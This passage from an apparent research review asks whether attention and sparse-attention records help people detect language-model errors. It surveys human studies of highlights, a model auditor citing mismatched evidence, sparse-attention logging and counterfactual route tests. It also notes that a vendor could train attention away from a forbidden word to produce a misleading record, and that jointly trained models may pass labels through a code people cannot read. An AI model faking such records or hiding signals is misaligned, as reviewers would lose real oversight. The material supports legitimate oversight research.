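| Select-then-predict (Bernoulli) | 79.0 | 93.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| Select-then-predict (HardKuma) | 83.8 | 93.5 | 79.3 | 71.5 |
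| Explainer trained together with the reader model | 96.8 | 98.5 | 58.0 | 93.5 |

*Success rates in percent.*

Attention clearly beat gradients when people read the selected words. Its near tie with erasure means less, because the erasure method repeatedly removes the word with the most attention. On film reviews, 85 percent of the words picked by attention and erasure were the same.

The case for sparse attention is weaker. People did no better with the top sparsemax words than with the top softmax words. On the full test sets, the word-counting model did better with sparsemax on sentence pairs (82.9 percent against 78.7), about the same on film reviews, and worse on news topics (95.9 against 97.6). These comparisons are doubtful because softmax and sparsemax belong to separately trained classifiers, and a higher success rate may just mean that one classifier's labels are easier to guess.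 Treviso and Martins say that success rates are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier.

These results don't contradict those of Meister and colleagues, who compared attention with how important each word was to the classifier. Treviso and Martins measured how well the selected words conveyed the classifier's label.

A selection can convey the label without being faithful. In the film review about Iran, a reader who sees only "disappointed" will guess "negative" and match the model, even though "Iran" determined the model's verdict. Treviso and Martins accordingly treat the reader's success at matching the model as a measure of plausibility. They also call sparse attention more faithful by construction, but they overlook that their classifier's encoder mixes information between words.

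An explainer that is given the classifier's label can also succeed by passing it on, using one word for "positive" and another for "negative". Treviso and Martins trained an explainer together with the word-counting reader and varied how often the explainer received the label. On film reviews, success on validation data rose from 93.0 percent when the explainer never received the label to 99.9 percent when it always did. Its choice of words also became more repetitive, with entropy falling from 6.2 to 3.7. If these values are in bits, that is like going from about 70 equally common words to 13.

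The explainer used in the test with people had seen the label 20 percent of the time. On sentence pairs, the word-counting model recovered the label from the explainer's words in 93.5 percent of cases, but people did so in only 58 percent. The two models may have learned a code that people couldn't read, like the comma and full stop in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

### When highlights make wrong answers more convincing

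*HoT* (2025) directly tested whether highlights help people detect errors. HoT, or Highlighted Chain of Thought, prompts a language model to mark the key facts in a question and the parts of its answer that use them. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, drawn from a pool in which half the answers were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

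| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights worked faster but accepted 45 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 28 percent for students without them. The loss of accuracy on wrong answers is better established than the gain on right ones. If the paper's margins are standard deviations across students and the groups were about equal in size, the loss is about 2.6 standard errors and the gain is less than one.

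The paper estimates that highlights would still improve accuracy overall, since language models are usually right. By these figures, that holds if the model is right more than about 75 percent of the time. But an audit with highlights would miss more errors than one without them. The model wrote these highlights itself, so they aren't a record of its attention. Highlights drawn from attention could well have the same effect, though, because they look much the same to a reader.

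In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers to judge whether a tutor's message to a student was effective praise. GPT-4 supplied a label and, in some conditions, highlights or written reasoning. Its label was right in 80 percent of the cases shown. The table shows how often participants were wrong on the cases GPT-4 got wrong.

| What participants saw | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
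|---|---|---|
| No label | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Label and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Label and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% |

Highlights had no significant effect on these errors or on overall accuracy, while reasoning made people follow wrong labels more often. Highlights also nearly doubled the time tutors took, from 5.9 to 11.1 seconds per case. However, each participant saw only four wrong labels in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The tutors were also young, averaging 22, and judging praise is very different from reviewing a contract or a patient's record.

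Highlights on single words may also fail to prompt people to check an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. Participants who saw the uncertainty of the whole answer reported searching the internet for 51 percent of wrong answers and 40 percent of right ones. Participants who saw marks on individual tokens, or no marks at all, didn't check wrong answers significantly more than right ones.

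### When showing evidence helps

Showing reviewers whole passages has worked better. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants checked details that a language model had extracted from news articles about wildlife research, such as where a study took place. About 30 percent of the answers were plausible but false, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland. Participants saw the full article, three passages from it, or an explanation by the model. Those who saw passages judged the answers about as accurately as those who saw the full article, and did so faster. Explanations also saved time but made people more likely to miss errors. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may be better for more complex answers.

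The passages came from a standard search formula that looks for paragraphs sharing words with the answer, so they helped people compare the answer with its source but didn't show what the model had used. That comparison may be all a reviewer needs to find false answers, but it wouldn't reveal that the model had reached a correct answer by a shortcut.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also reports a benefit from evidence. Raters checked facts with help from an AI assistant, in cases where the assistant was unsure. Showing them only the evidence and search results raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the assistant's judgement was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. The paper notes that the evidence may have been valid even when the judgement was wrong, so the result doesn't show that raters can resist misleading evidence. The study also differs from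 an audit because an auditor sees the model's answer as well as the evidence.

### Internal evidence in policy audits

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how evidence from inside a model affects an auditor's reports. The auditor was a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy. It always had the passage, and Yoo varied the additional evidence across ten conditions, producing 600 reports. The internal evidence described how another small model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage. It included readable labels for patterns of activity and the words that intermediate layers pointed to, but no attention weights.

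Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. High scores are good except for misuse.

| Additional evidence | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts and notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence for a different passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

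The last row matters most to reviewers. The auditor cited internal evidence for the wrong passage almost as often as evidence for the right one (9.65 citations per report versus 10.13). In 39 of the 60 reports with mismatched evidence, the content was largely correct but the auditor badly misused the evidence, and it warned that the evidence was weak in only three of those 39. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would have approved many of these reports.

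The misuse scores are less informative because they mostly measure reliance on irrelevant internal evidence, so reports without any internal evidence could hardly score above 1. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the most useful reports, but the combined package averaged 23 items, compared with 3 for the excerpts and notes.

Yoo's control with mismatched evidence would work equally well for attention records, and his results are a good reason not to treat citations as a sign of quality. The low scores for internal evidence may not apply to attention records, because his auditor had to explain what a policy said, and Gemma's internal activity has little bearing on that. That activity could matter much more to someone who asks what Gemma relied on. Yoo also says he didn't test whether mismatched evidence would fool human auditors.

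### A trial with planted shortcuts

No published trial seems to have given people a sparse-attention record from a current language model and measured whether they caught more of the model's errors. Such a trial could combine planted errors, as in Irons and colleagues' study, with a false record like Yoo's.

Experimenters could train a model with sparse attention on discharge summaries in which one clinic's name nearly always accompanies a certain diagnosis code. They would then edit the notes to confirm that the model chooses the code based on the clinic's name and not the medical evidence. The trial should include notes where this shortcut gives a wrong code, notes where it happens to give the right one, and notes where the model uses the medical evidence. An attention record could help most when the code is right but based on the clinic's name, because reviewers can't detect that problem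 by comparing the code with the note.

The reviewers should be professional coders, all of whom see the full note and the model's code. The experimenters would assign them at random to groups that differ in what else they see:

- **Control:** nothing more.
- **True record:** the passages that the model selected.
- **False record:** equally long passages from the same note that look like good medical evidence and leave out the clinic's name.
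- **Search results:** passages that share words with the code's description.

The false record has to come from the same note, because a coder would notice another patient's text. It imitates the misleading record a vendor could produce by training a model's attention away from a forbidden word, as Pruthi and colleagues did. The group given search results shows whether any benefit comes from knowing what the model selected or just from having less to read.

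The experimenters also need to decide in advance how to reduce the model's many selections to a few passages. For each note, they should check whether the true record contains the clinic's name. If an early layer has already copied the name elsewhere, the record may omit it, and a reviewer who then misses the shortcut does so because the record is incomplete.

Reviewers would say whether the code is right and whether the model had proper grounds for it. The results should separately report the share of faulty cases they catch and the share of sound cases they wrongly reject, since a record could raise both by making people suspicious. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50 to 65 percent, each group needs about 170 judgements of faulty cases. With ten faulty cases per person, each group needs at least 17 reviewers, and probably more, because one person's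 judgements aren't independent of each other.

The record is useful for finding errors if coders with the true record catch more faulty cases than both the control group and the group with search results, without rejecting more of the sound ones. If coders with the false record catch fewer faulty cases than the control group, a hospital could do worse by showing its reviewers an untested record than by showing them none.

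## Tests on long-context language models

The trial with planted shortcuts needs a record of what the model selected. Sparse-attention models already make these selections to reduce computation, so an operator could in principle save them. The record would help a reviewer only if it is short enough to read and the model's answer depends on what it lists.

### What a model could log

At every layer, a sparse-attention model produces a list of the tokens or blocks that each query attends to. A log could store each list with the query's position, the layer and, if heads select separately, the head. It should also store the selector's scores, because the list doesn't show how close a dropped passage came to being selected.

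*LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that the Chinese technology company Meituan uses in its LongCat models. It builds on DeepSeek's indexer. Each query reads about 2,048 tokens: the first 16, the most recent 1,024, and about a thousand that the indexer picks from the text in between. LongCat-Flash-Lite, the smaller model tested in the paper, has 28 attention layers, so a full log of the positions read would hold about 57,000 positions for each token. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens, that is 7.3 billion positions, or 29 gigabytes at four bytes each.

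An operator could leave out the first and most recent tokens, because a fixed rule determines them, and store one list for every two layers, because layers share selections in pairs. Together, these changes would reduce the log to about 7 gigabytes. Logging only the selections made while the model writes a 500-token answer would take about 28 megabytes. That log would be easy to store but would still contain 7 million positions.

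The software that runs LongCat never builds a complete map of its selections, so Zan and colleagues recomputed them with separate, equivalent code to draw one. The running system must hold each list of selected tokens briefly, because the attention layer fetches those tokens and the next layer reuses the list. An operator could save the list then, which is safer than recomputing it because the selection method can change with the length of the text. Beyond about 256,000 tokens, LongCat first ranks pages of 128 tokens by averages over groups of eight, then scores individual tokens only on the best 1,024 pages. A log should distinguish tokens on the other pages, which are never scored individually, from tokens that the indexer scored and rejected.

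### Why almost every token gets read

Even a complete log will rarely show that a passage went unread. In LongCat, the 1,023 tokens after any token attend to it at every layer, whatever the indexer selects. Content can also pass through these local windows, moving up to 1,023 positions per layer, or about 28,600 over 28 layers, without the indexer selecting anything. In a longer document, a single selection by the indexer can then carry it the rest of the way.

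The indexer's own selections also accumulate across queries. If each query independently had a 22 percent chance of selecting a given token, the chance that at least one of ten queries selected it would be 92 percent. Real queries tend to select the same tokens, so the true figure would be lower, but a long answer involves hundreds of queries at every layer.

A reviewer who merges all the routes will therefore get most of the document. Keeping only the answer tokens' routes gives a shorter list but can omit text that influenced the answer through other positions, such as the middle record in Allchin's chains.

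### Routes that include random tokens

Under a top-k rule, every token in the route scored at least as high as every token outside it. Some newer methods don't guarantee this, because they fill part of the route at random. In Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Sparse Attention*, the method starts with a cheap estimate of each token's attention score and turns the estimates into probabilities that sum to one. For a budget of *k* tokens, it then finds the number λ for which:

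sum over *i* of min(1, λ × probability of *i*) = *k*

The model always reads a token if λ times its probability is at least 1. It fills the rest of the budget with random draws that favour tokens with higher estimates.

Suppose six tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and the budget is three. Then λ is 4, only the first token is certain to be read, and the method makes two draws from the other five. The model therefore skips the second-ranked token in 36 percent of runs and reads the lowest-ranked one in about 15 percent.

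To compensate for the tokens it didn't draw, the method divides each drawn token's weight by its chance of being drawn. If it draws the last token, it multiplies that token's weight by about 6.5 before rescaling. This gives a better estimate of dense attention, but the attention weights don't restore the ranking, so a reviewer could mistake a token drawn by luck for important evidence.

Joshi and colleagues also describe vAttention, an earlier method that keeps the top tokens and gives all the others an equal chance of being drawn. A randomly drawn token's presence in the route is therefore not evidence that it is relevant. For either method, a log would need to include which tokens were certain to be kept, which were drawn, and the probability of each draw. It would also need to include the random seed so that a tester could reproduce the route.

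Random draws can improve accuracy. On a set of hard retrieval tasks with about 128,000 tokens of context, Ministral-3-8B scored 69.3 percent with the new method while reading one token in fifty. The best practical alternative scored 63.8 percent, and dense attention scored 81.5 percent.

In another of their comparisons, with 32,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.8 percent with dense attention but 78.8 percent when it read only the tokens with the highest exact attention scores. Some correct answers must therefore have depended on tokens below the cut-off. Adding random draws within the same budget raised the score to 83.7 percent. At 128,000 tokens, the exact ranking did better than the random draws (56.1 percent against 47.5), but both scored well below dense attention. The two Qwen3.5 models lost almost nothing under either method, so the importance of the discarded text depends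 on the model.

### LongCat's indexer on one planted fact

Zan and colleagues examined LongCat's selections on a text of about 6,000 tokens. The text contained 78 lines, each pairing two random identifiers, and a question asking for the partner of one identifier. They compared the indexer's selection with the model's full attention using two measures. Overlap is the share of the 2,048 most-attended tokens that the selection contains, and coverage is the share of all attention that falls on selected tokens.

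| Layer | Overlap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.640 | 0.970 |
| 13, reusing layer 12's selection | 0.665 | 0.980 |
| 26 | 0.621 | 0.949 |
| 27, reusing layer 26's selection | 0.562 | 0.979 |

The selection kept about a third of this text, so random selection would have given an overlap of about 0.34. The real selection did clearly better but still missed more than a third of the most-attended tokens. It lost little attention because many of those tokens have tiny weights. A reviewer therefore can't conclude much from whether a token is on the list without knowing its weight.

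The tokens that LongCat always keeps also account for much of the 95 to 98 percent coverage. In a dense version of the model, on other texts, the first few tokens and the recent window received about 83 percent of the attention. If their share was similar here, the indexer recovered 12 to 15 of the remaining 17 percentage points, which is good but less impressive than the coverage figures suggest.

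At layer 26, the indexer selected for the question's tokens an average of 58 percent of the tokens in the line with the answer, compared with 22 percent in an average line. Within the line with the answer, it selected the identifier and its partner more often than other tokens. But many more lines did not contain the answer. If the lines are about equally long, only about 4 percent of the indexer's selections came from the one that did, so a reviewer who saw all the selections would mostly be reading distractors.

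One example can't establish Zan and colleagues' conclusion that the indexer "reliably locates the relevant tokens", and this example was easy. The question repeated the identifier exactly, only one line matched it, and the model could read a third of the text. In a long contract, the same number of tokens would cover a much smaller share of the text, and the relevant clause might use different words from the question.

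With a planted fact, as with Allchin's records, we know in advance which text a correct answer must rely on. In an ordinary document, several passages may support the answer, and we would have to learn from the log which ones the model used. Zan and colleagues didn't hide any selected text to see whether the answer changed, so their analysis shows how well the indexer predicts attention but doesn't measure reliance.

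Good coverage on test documents also doesn't guarantee good coverage on a new document. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for selectors whose work per token grows substantially more slowly than the length of the text. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such selector can always find a small set of tokens that receives a fixed share of the attention, even on inputs where a few tokens receive most of it. The limit concerns worst cases, which may be rare in real documents, and it doesn't apply to an indexer that scores every earlier token.

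### Forcing a model to read different blocks

A tester can check whether an answer depends on the route by changing the route while keeping the prompt and the model's weights fixed. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They used a block-sparse method that ranks blocks of 128 tokens by the model's own attention scores and discards a quarter or half of them.

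One task was to retrieve the value that belongs to a key. The other, SciFact, was to decide whether scientific evidence supports or refutes a claim. Ren and colleagues used only questions that the models had answered correctly, 58 per model for retrieval and 99 or 100 for claims. They recorded each model's route, then forced it to use either a route with the correct evidence or one with wrong evidence. The outcome was a margin:

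margin = log probability of the wrong answer − log probability of the right answer

The table shows how much higher the margin was with the wrong evidence.

| Model | Retrieval, 25% discarded | Retrieval, 50% discarded | Claims, 25% discarded | Claims, 50% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.005* | 0.068 | 0.638 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.022 | 0.074 | −0.136* | −0.079* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.112 | 0.128 | 1.550 | 1.827 |
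| Qwen3-8B | 0.087 | 0.047 | 2.078 | 1.635 |

*An asterisk marks a 95 percent confidence interval that includes zero.*

Wrong evidence significantly raised the margin in 13 of the 16 cells and never significantly lowered it. Replaying a model's own recorded route changed no answers, so the replay procedure doesn't seem to have caused the differences. These results are good evidence that the choice of blocks affects these models' output.

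The size of the effect varies widely. A gap of 2.078 means that the odds of the wrong answer against the right one were eight times as high, but on the retrieval task the largest gap raised these odds by only 14 percent. That gap should have been much larger if the forced route had cut the model off from the only record with the answer. The route may not have fully hidden the record, because other positions that had already read it could have passed its content to the answer.

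Ren and colleagues claim in their abstract that the forced routes changed "output decisions" in 13 of 16 cells, but their results are changes in the margin. A model can become less confident in the right answer and still give it. They don't report how often the forced routes changed an answer.

Ren and colleagues also tested models trained with dense attention and imposed sparsity afterwards, using a fixed scoring rule instead of a learned selector. The results may therefore differ for a model like DeepSeek's, which adapts to its indexer during training. The replay method would work on any model that lets a tester set the route. An auditor could check a highlighted passage by replaying the model's own route with only that passage's blocks removed. Ren and colleagues instead compared two artificial routes, so their results don't show which blocks the original answer relied on.

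### Correct, misleading and blank cards

In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues looked at which text the selector keeps when it is free to choose. They added three cards of 128 tokens to each prompt. The blank card repeated a whitespace token. The gold card replaced one token in the middle with the label of the correct answer, and the misleading card replaced it with the label of a wrong answer. They averaged over all six orders of the cards and rotated the labels, so that neither position nor a preference for a particular label could explain the results.

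| Model and task | Gold card kept | Misleading card kept | Blank card kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retrieval | 75.8% | 75.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | 75.0% | 75.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, claims | 78.1% | 78.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, claims | 79.2% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

The selector kept gold and misleading cards equally often. It kept both more often than blank cards, by 26 to 29 percentage points for Qwen3 but only 8 to 13 for Llama.

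A selector treats right and wrong labels equally because it compares the current query with the keys of earlier text, and a false answer can match the query as well as a true one. If a contract contains both a valid deadline and a forged one, a query about the deadline should match both. The presence of a passage in the route can therefore show that it looked relevant, but not that it is correct.

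These cards are a weak test of the point, though. The gold and misleading cards differ by one token in 128, so a selector that scores whole blocks had little basis for telling them apart. The comparison with whitespace also doesn't show that the selector detected relevance, since any ordinary word might have stood out from whitespace. A stronger test would compare selection rates for a true passage, a false passage on the same subject, and an unrelated passage.

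The preference may also depend on how much the selector discards. The table's figures combine runs that discarded a quarter of the blocks with runs that discarded half. For Qwen3 on retrieval, the paper reports a rate of 99.4 percent for the labelled card when the selector discarded a quarter. If that is the share of selections that kept the card, and the table's figure is a simple average of the two settings, the selector kept the card only about 52 percent of the time when it discarded half, compared with 50 percent for an average block.

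### The comparison with dense attention

Ren and colleagues then asked whether sparse attention makes a misleading card more or less influential than dense attention does. Under sparse attention, they forced the route to include the misleading card and then the blank card in its place, and measured the change in the margin. Under dense attention, where the model reads everything, they replaced the label on the misleading card with whitespace. The result is the difference between the two effects:

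difference = effect under sparse attention − effect under dense attention

A positive number means sparse attention made the misleading card more influential. A repeat of the experiment used real passages instead of one-token labels.

| Model and task | Label, 25% discarded | Label, 50% | Label, 75% | Passage, 25% | Passage, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retrieval | −0.31 | 0.16 | 0.93 | −2.15 | −2.01 |
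| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | −0.73 | −0.70 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, claims | 0.19 | 0.08* | −0.08* | −1.36* | −1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, claims | −0.53 | −0.46 | −0.29 | −0.37 | −0.36 |

*An asterisk marks a 95 percent confidence interval that includes zero.*

With real passages, every estimate is negative, so sparse attention appears to have reduced the influence of misleading text. In a separate experiment, Ren and colleagues deleted stored tokens to save memory, and misleading SciFact passages also succeeded less often, by about 1 percentage point in Qwen2.5-7B and 10 to 16 points in Qwen3-8B. These results are reassuring for the tested models, but they fit poorly with the paper's warning that sparse attention may amplify misleading content. The evidence for amplification comes from the one-token labels in Qwen3.

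Each cell of the passage results covers only 16 questions, and the interval for Qwen3 on claims runs from −2.87 to 0.05. The paper describes the misleading SciFact card as evidence for the wrong label in one place and as the first distractor passage in another. These are different tests, because an irrelevant passage gives a model much less reason to change its answer.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the sparse route excludes the gold card when it includes the misleading card, whereas the dense model sees both. The difference between the two effects may therefore come partly from hiding the correct answer, and not from sparsity in general. Ren and colleagues state that their two operations agree to within 0.044 when nothing is discarded, but that can't be true of the operations themselves. If every block is visible, swapping one block for another in the route has no effect,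 while replacing the label changes the margin by 4.48 in Qwen3 on retrieval. The 0.044 comes from comparing two software implementations of dense attention.

Ren and colleagues specified three tests before the experiment, all on results pooled across models and tasks. None was significant (p = 0.995, 0.771 and 0.541). They argue that positive and negative effects cancelled out, and they present the null results as support for their view that averages hide such effects. But the eight label results at 25 and 50 percent average −0.29, so they don't cancel. A test for amplification alone would also give a null result if sparse attention mostly weakened the misleading card. The paper acknowledges that its later tests on separate cells are exploratory.

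The paper also contradicts itself about the effect of discarding more blocks, saying in some places that every cell moves toward amplification and in others that three of four do. The table supports three of four, since Qwen3 on claims moves the other way. Ren and colleagues call that a sign reversal, but the last value in that cell isn't distinguishable from zero. If you toss four coins, at least three will match five times out of eight, so the pattern is weak evidence for a general rule, even though the rise for Qwen3 on retrieval is large.

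They attribute the mixed signs to two opposing effects. Selection gives more influence to the blocks it keeps, but discarding blocks also breaks the connections through which text reaches the answer. As direct evidence for the second effect, they blocked attention in both directions between the misleading card and every other block in a dense model. The card's influence fell from 4.48 to exactly zero in all 1,536 runs.

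Any model would give that result, because the mask cut every path from the card to the output. The zero confirms that the mask worked, but it doesn't show that ordinary sparse attention weakens evidence this way. With a quarter of the blocks discarded, the influence was 4.09, and its confidence interval overlaps the dense model's.

### Reading citations from one attention head

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, tries to make attention directly usable by a reviewer by taking citations for each part of an answer from a single attention head. It uses dense models, but the same method could be applied to a sparse model if the log included the attention weights.

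The method first uses 200 example questions with long documents to choose the head. For each clause of the model's answer, a separate text encoder finds the source sentence closest in meaning. A head scores well if its most-attended token usually falls in that sentence. It loses points if it concentrates on one sentence when no source sentence matches the clause.

Once the head is chosen, the model answers normally. The method averages the head's attention over the words of each clause and adds it up for each source sentence. It then computes a confidence score:

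confidence = sentence's share of the attention − entropy of the shares / log(number of sentences)

The method cites sentences that score above −0.7 and receive more than half the top sentence's share of attention. This threshold is lenient. If a clause's attention were spread evenly over 25 sentences in a 100-sentence document, the method would still cite all 25.

On LongBench-Cite, a set of questions about long documents, citations read from the models' attention had an average F1 of 82.7 to 86.4 percent across four models. Matching sentences by similarity gave 65.8 to 68.2 percent. LongCite-8B, a model trained to write citations, scored 72.0 percent with its own citations and 86.4 percent with those read from its attention. The answers didn't change, because the method only observes the model. Scores were lowest on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, at 67.9 to 78.7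 percent.

These figures measure whether the cited sentences support the answer, as judged by GPT-4o. A citation gets full marks if it supports the answer, even if the model never used that sentence. The method also favours plausibility because it selects a head that points where a reader would expect. The high scores make this a promising way to help people check an answer against its source, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness.

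The paper includes no causal test of its own, but it cites an earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that disabling retrieval heads makes models worse at recalling facts from long texts. They disabled groups of heads chosen because they copy words exactly, and the new method selects partly different heads. A model may also need a selected head without needing the sentence that head attends to. A direct test would remove the cited sentences and compare the effect with that of removing equally relevant sentences the method didn't cite.

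In one of the paper's examples, LongCite-8B was asked when the arena that hosted a certain ice hockey game was completed, and it answered 1998. The model cited a sentence describing the arena, while the attention method cited one saying that the game took place there. The paper treats the second citation as a correction. But neither sentence, as quoted, gives the year, so a reviewer couldn't confirm the answer from either. If the model took 1998 from elsewhere in the document or learned it in training, the attention citation missed the source of the answer.

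### Using attention to steer an explanation

A model can also explain its decision in words, but it may name evidence it didn't use. *Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, ACL 2026) tested such explanations with counterfactuals and found them often unfaithful. In a counterfactual test, the experimenter changes the input and checks whether the decision responds as the explanation implies. For example, if a model says it rejected a claim because of a missed deadline, editing the input so that the deadline was met should change the decision.

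Their remedy needs no further training. An attribution method first scores how much each input token contributed to the model's decision. The researchers then use these scores to adjust the model's attention while it writes its explanation. They report that this significantly improved faithfulness across several models, benchmarks and prompts.

This study tests explanations by changing the input, which is a more direct causal check than in the work on citations. However, it uses attention to influence what the model writes afterwards, and the evidence about the original decision comes from the attribution scores. If those scores miss a passage, the guided explanation will probably miss it too, and may be just as convincing. Alon and colleagues show an improvement on average, so an auditor with one disputed decision would still have to change the passage identified in the explanation and rerun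 the model.
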